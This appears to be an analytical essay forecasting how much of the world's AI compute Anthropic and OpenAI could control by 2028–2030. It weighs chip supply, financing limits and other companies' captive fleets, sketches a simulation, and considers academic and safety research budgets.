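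Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Because chips would also improve, world compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Two labs that kept quadrupling their compute each year would more than double their share of the world total annually, so their growth would soon have to slow too.

The forecast for SpaceXAI already looks wrong. Dean expected the company to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 and to use all of its own chips. It had only 0.62 million in total at the end of that year, and in 2026 it rented much of its capacity to Anthropic. The forecast of an 11 per cent share for Anthropic at the end of 2027 is probably too low. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.6-fold, Anthropic will pass that share in mid-2027.

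### Will two labs control most compute by 2028?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a short item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity this year, 50 next year and 70 the year after (apparently 2026 to 2028). By the end of 2027, the two labs would account for half of the additions. New chips deliver three to five times as much compute per watt as the previous generation, so that half would provide more compute than all the older chips.

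The comparison with older chips holds up. At OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 need about 22 gigawatts, so the world would have about 102 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Half of the 70 gigawatts added in 2028 would provide as much compute as 105 to 175 gigawatts of older chips.

But the other half of the new chips, which would go to everyone else, would be just as efficient. Because the two labs would start with less than half of the existing stock, they would need more than half of 2028's additions to control most compute by the end of that year.

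How much more they would need depends on their capacity by then. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each lab will have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. If together they also took half of the 50 gigawatts added in 2027, they would have about 36. They would then need 54 to 57 per cent of the additions in 2028, slightly more than Patel's figure of half.

Taking half of the additions in 2027 would itself be difficult. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, and Anthropic has the same, the two labs would add about 13 gigawatts that year, only a quarter of Patel's world total.

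The growth rates published in late 2026 give a range of dates around Patel's. You estimated that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which makes their combined growth about 3.4-fold. Their compute grows at the same rate if its price stays constant, or 4.4-fold a year if each dollar buys 30 per cent more compute every year, as has been typical of AI chips. With world compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the two labs' share would rise from 18 per cent at the end of 2025 to half between late 2027 and autumn 2029. These dates assume constant growth rates, which are unlikely over so many years.

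### What could slow the two labs?

The chips that other companies keep for themselves limit how large Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share can become. At the end of 2025 Google kept about half of its compute for its own use, or roughly 12 per cent of all chips sold. Meta owned another 12 per cent and Chinese companies 5 per cent. If these proportions lasted until 2030, Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't exceed 71 per cent even if they rented every other chip. A share of 80 per cent would require Google or Meta to stop building AI for themselves, or to fall far behind in buying chips. Google told investors in February 2026 that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business that year, so it was not planning a large shift towards outside customers.

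Money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, as Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's borrowing, but it could become one by 2028. Each gigawatt in Anthropic's deals costs up to $34.5 billion for chips and about $10.6 billion for buildings. Patel's forecast would require the two labs to grow from 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 75 at the end of 2028, which would cost over $3 trillion at those prices. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cover little more than a quarter of the increase.

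The labs' growth will also be harder to pay for once they use most of the world's compute, because they can then grow only as fast as chip production. You points out that spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year to keep compute growing fourfold a year. If each dollar buys 30 per cent more compute every year, spending would have to triple annually. It would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $27 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of the world's current annual output. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, the labs' compute will be growing much more slowly by then.

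Revenue growth could slow sooner. The two labs' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, after more than quadrupling in 2025. You and Bye consider whether the jump in revenue from coding agents was a one-off. Revenue can grow because models improve or because more people adopt the existing ones, and adoption usually levels off after a few years. If the labs' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

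A slump in demand for AI would not necessarily reduce the labs' share, though, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon would buy fewer chips too. The labs' share would fall only if they cut back more sharply than everyone else, which could happen if lenders lost confidence in them while those three companies could still draw on profits from other businesses.

Shortages of chips and power have a similarly mixed effect. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic tightened its customers' usage limits at peak hours and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. Both labs would have grown faster with more chips. But a shortage also slows the growth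 of the world's total compute, and the buyers who can pay the most may still gain share.

Regulation has so far favoured the American labs, because export controls reduce what their Chinese rivals can buy or rent. China's own chips don't yet make up for the lost compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A limit on how much compute one developer may use would instead disadvantage the American labs, and a forecast to 2030 should allow for it.

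### A forecast with limits

A simulation could account for these limits. Each run would draw the labs' starting sizes from Epoch AI's intervals, using the same world total and installation lag for every lab. For each later year, it would draw the amount of new compute that chip makers sell, one shock shared by all buyers, and a separate shock for each lab.

The simulation would set aside the chips that Google, Meta and Chinese companies keep for themselves, then divide the rest among the labs in proportion to their bids. It would also close some labs, add new ones of different sizes, and occasionally move a whole data centre from one lab to another. After thousands of runs, the forecaster would report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the shares held by the largest one, two and five labs. These should be the largest labs in 2030, because today's leaders may have fallen behind by then.

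A simpler calculation gives an idea of how wide the range would be. Let s be the combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI. The ratio s ÷ (1 − s) compares their compute with everyone else's, and each year

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) changes by d + e

Here d is a lasting difference in growth between the two labs and everyone else, and e is that year's random variation. The labs' share cannot exceed 100 per cent, however fast they grow.

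Suppose that d is most likely 0.2, which means that the labs outgrow everyone else by 22 per cent a year, and that d and e each have a standard deviation of 0.2. If d is one standard deviation lower, the labs have no growth advantage, and if it is one higher, they grow slightly faster than in You's illustration. These values are judgements, not estimates from data.

The simulation starts from the two labs' share of 18 per cent at the end of 2025 and gives a median of 38 per cent at the end of 2030, with a 90 per cent range of 9 to 79 per cent. The two labs have about a one in three chance of holding more than half by then. The simulation does not set aside the other companies' fleets, and doing so would cut off the part of the range above the 71 per cent ceiling.

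Most of the uncertainty comes from d. Knowing that d was exactly 0.2 would narrow the range to 23–56 per cent, whereas removing all the yearly luck would narrow it only to 11–76 per cent.

Some of the inputs to a full simulation are fairly well known. Chip makers' accounts limit how wrong estimates of world sales can be, OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity at the end of three different years, and Anthropic now has to publish its accounts every quarter. Epoch AI's data on individual sites cover an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute.

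The amounts that Google and Meta allocate to their AI labs are much less certain. There is hardly any evidence for some inputs, including how suppliers ration scarce chips, how often large labs fail and how long a fast-growing lab keeps its advantage. A forecaster would have to use values from other industries and show how much the results depend on those values.

### Academic and safety budgets

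If world compute grows 2.6-fold a year and a dollar buys 30 per cent more compute each year, a group has to double its compute budget every year to keep its share. A university with a flat budget would have 3.7 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2025, but its share would fall to 1/32 of its 2025 level.

Academic hardware has improved faster than that. The GPU capability of the median language-processing paper rose almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, about 1.7-fold a year. If world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, another fourteenfold rise by 2030 would still leave academic projects with about a ninth of their present share. If world growth slows to 1.7-fold a year after 2027, as Dean's figures imply, their share would stop falling then.

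Funding for safety research roughly tripled in 2026, about as fast as OpenAI's compute spending, but it is very unlikely to keep tripling every year until 2030. Suppose safety funders receive a tenth of the $40 billion a year that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add to American philanthropy. Added to the $1.85 billion they expected to give in 2026, that would give them almost $6 billion a year. If OpenAI's compute spending only doubled each year, it would reach $800 billion in 2030. Safety funding would then fall from 3.7 per cent of that spending to 0.7 per cent, though a slump in AI would reduce both the funding and the spending.

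Safety teams inside the labs could gain much more compute even if their share stays small. Dean assumes that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, takes 3 to 5 per cent of the leading lab's internal workloads, which exclude training runs and serving customers. That would be about 3,000 H100e in 2024 and 280,000 in late 2027. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and the labs haven't published figures that would confirm it.
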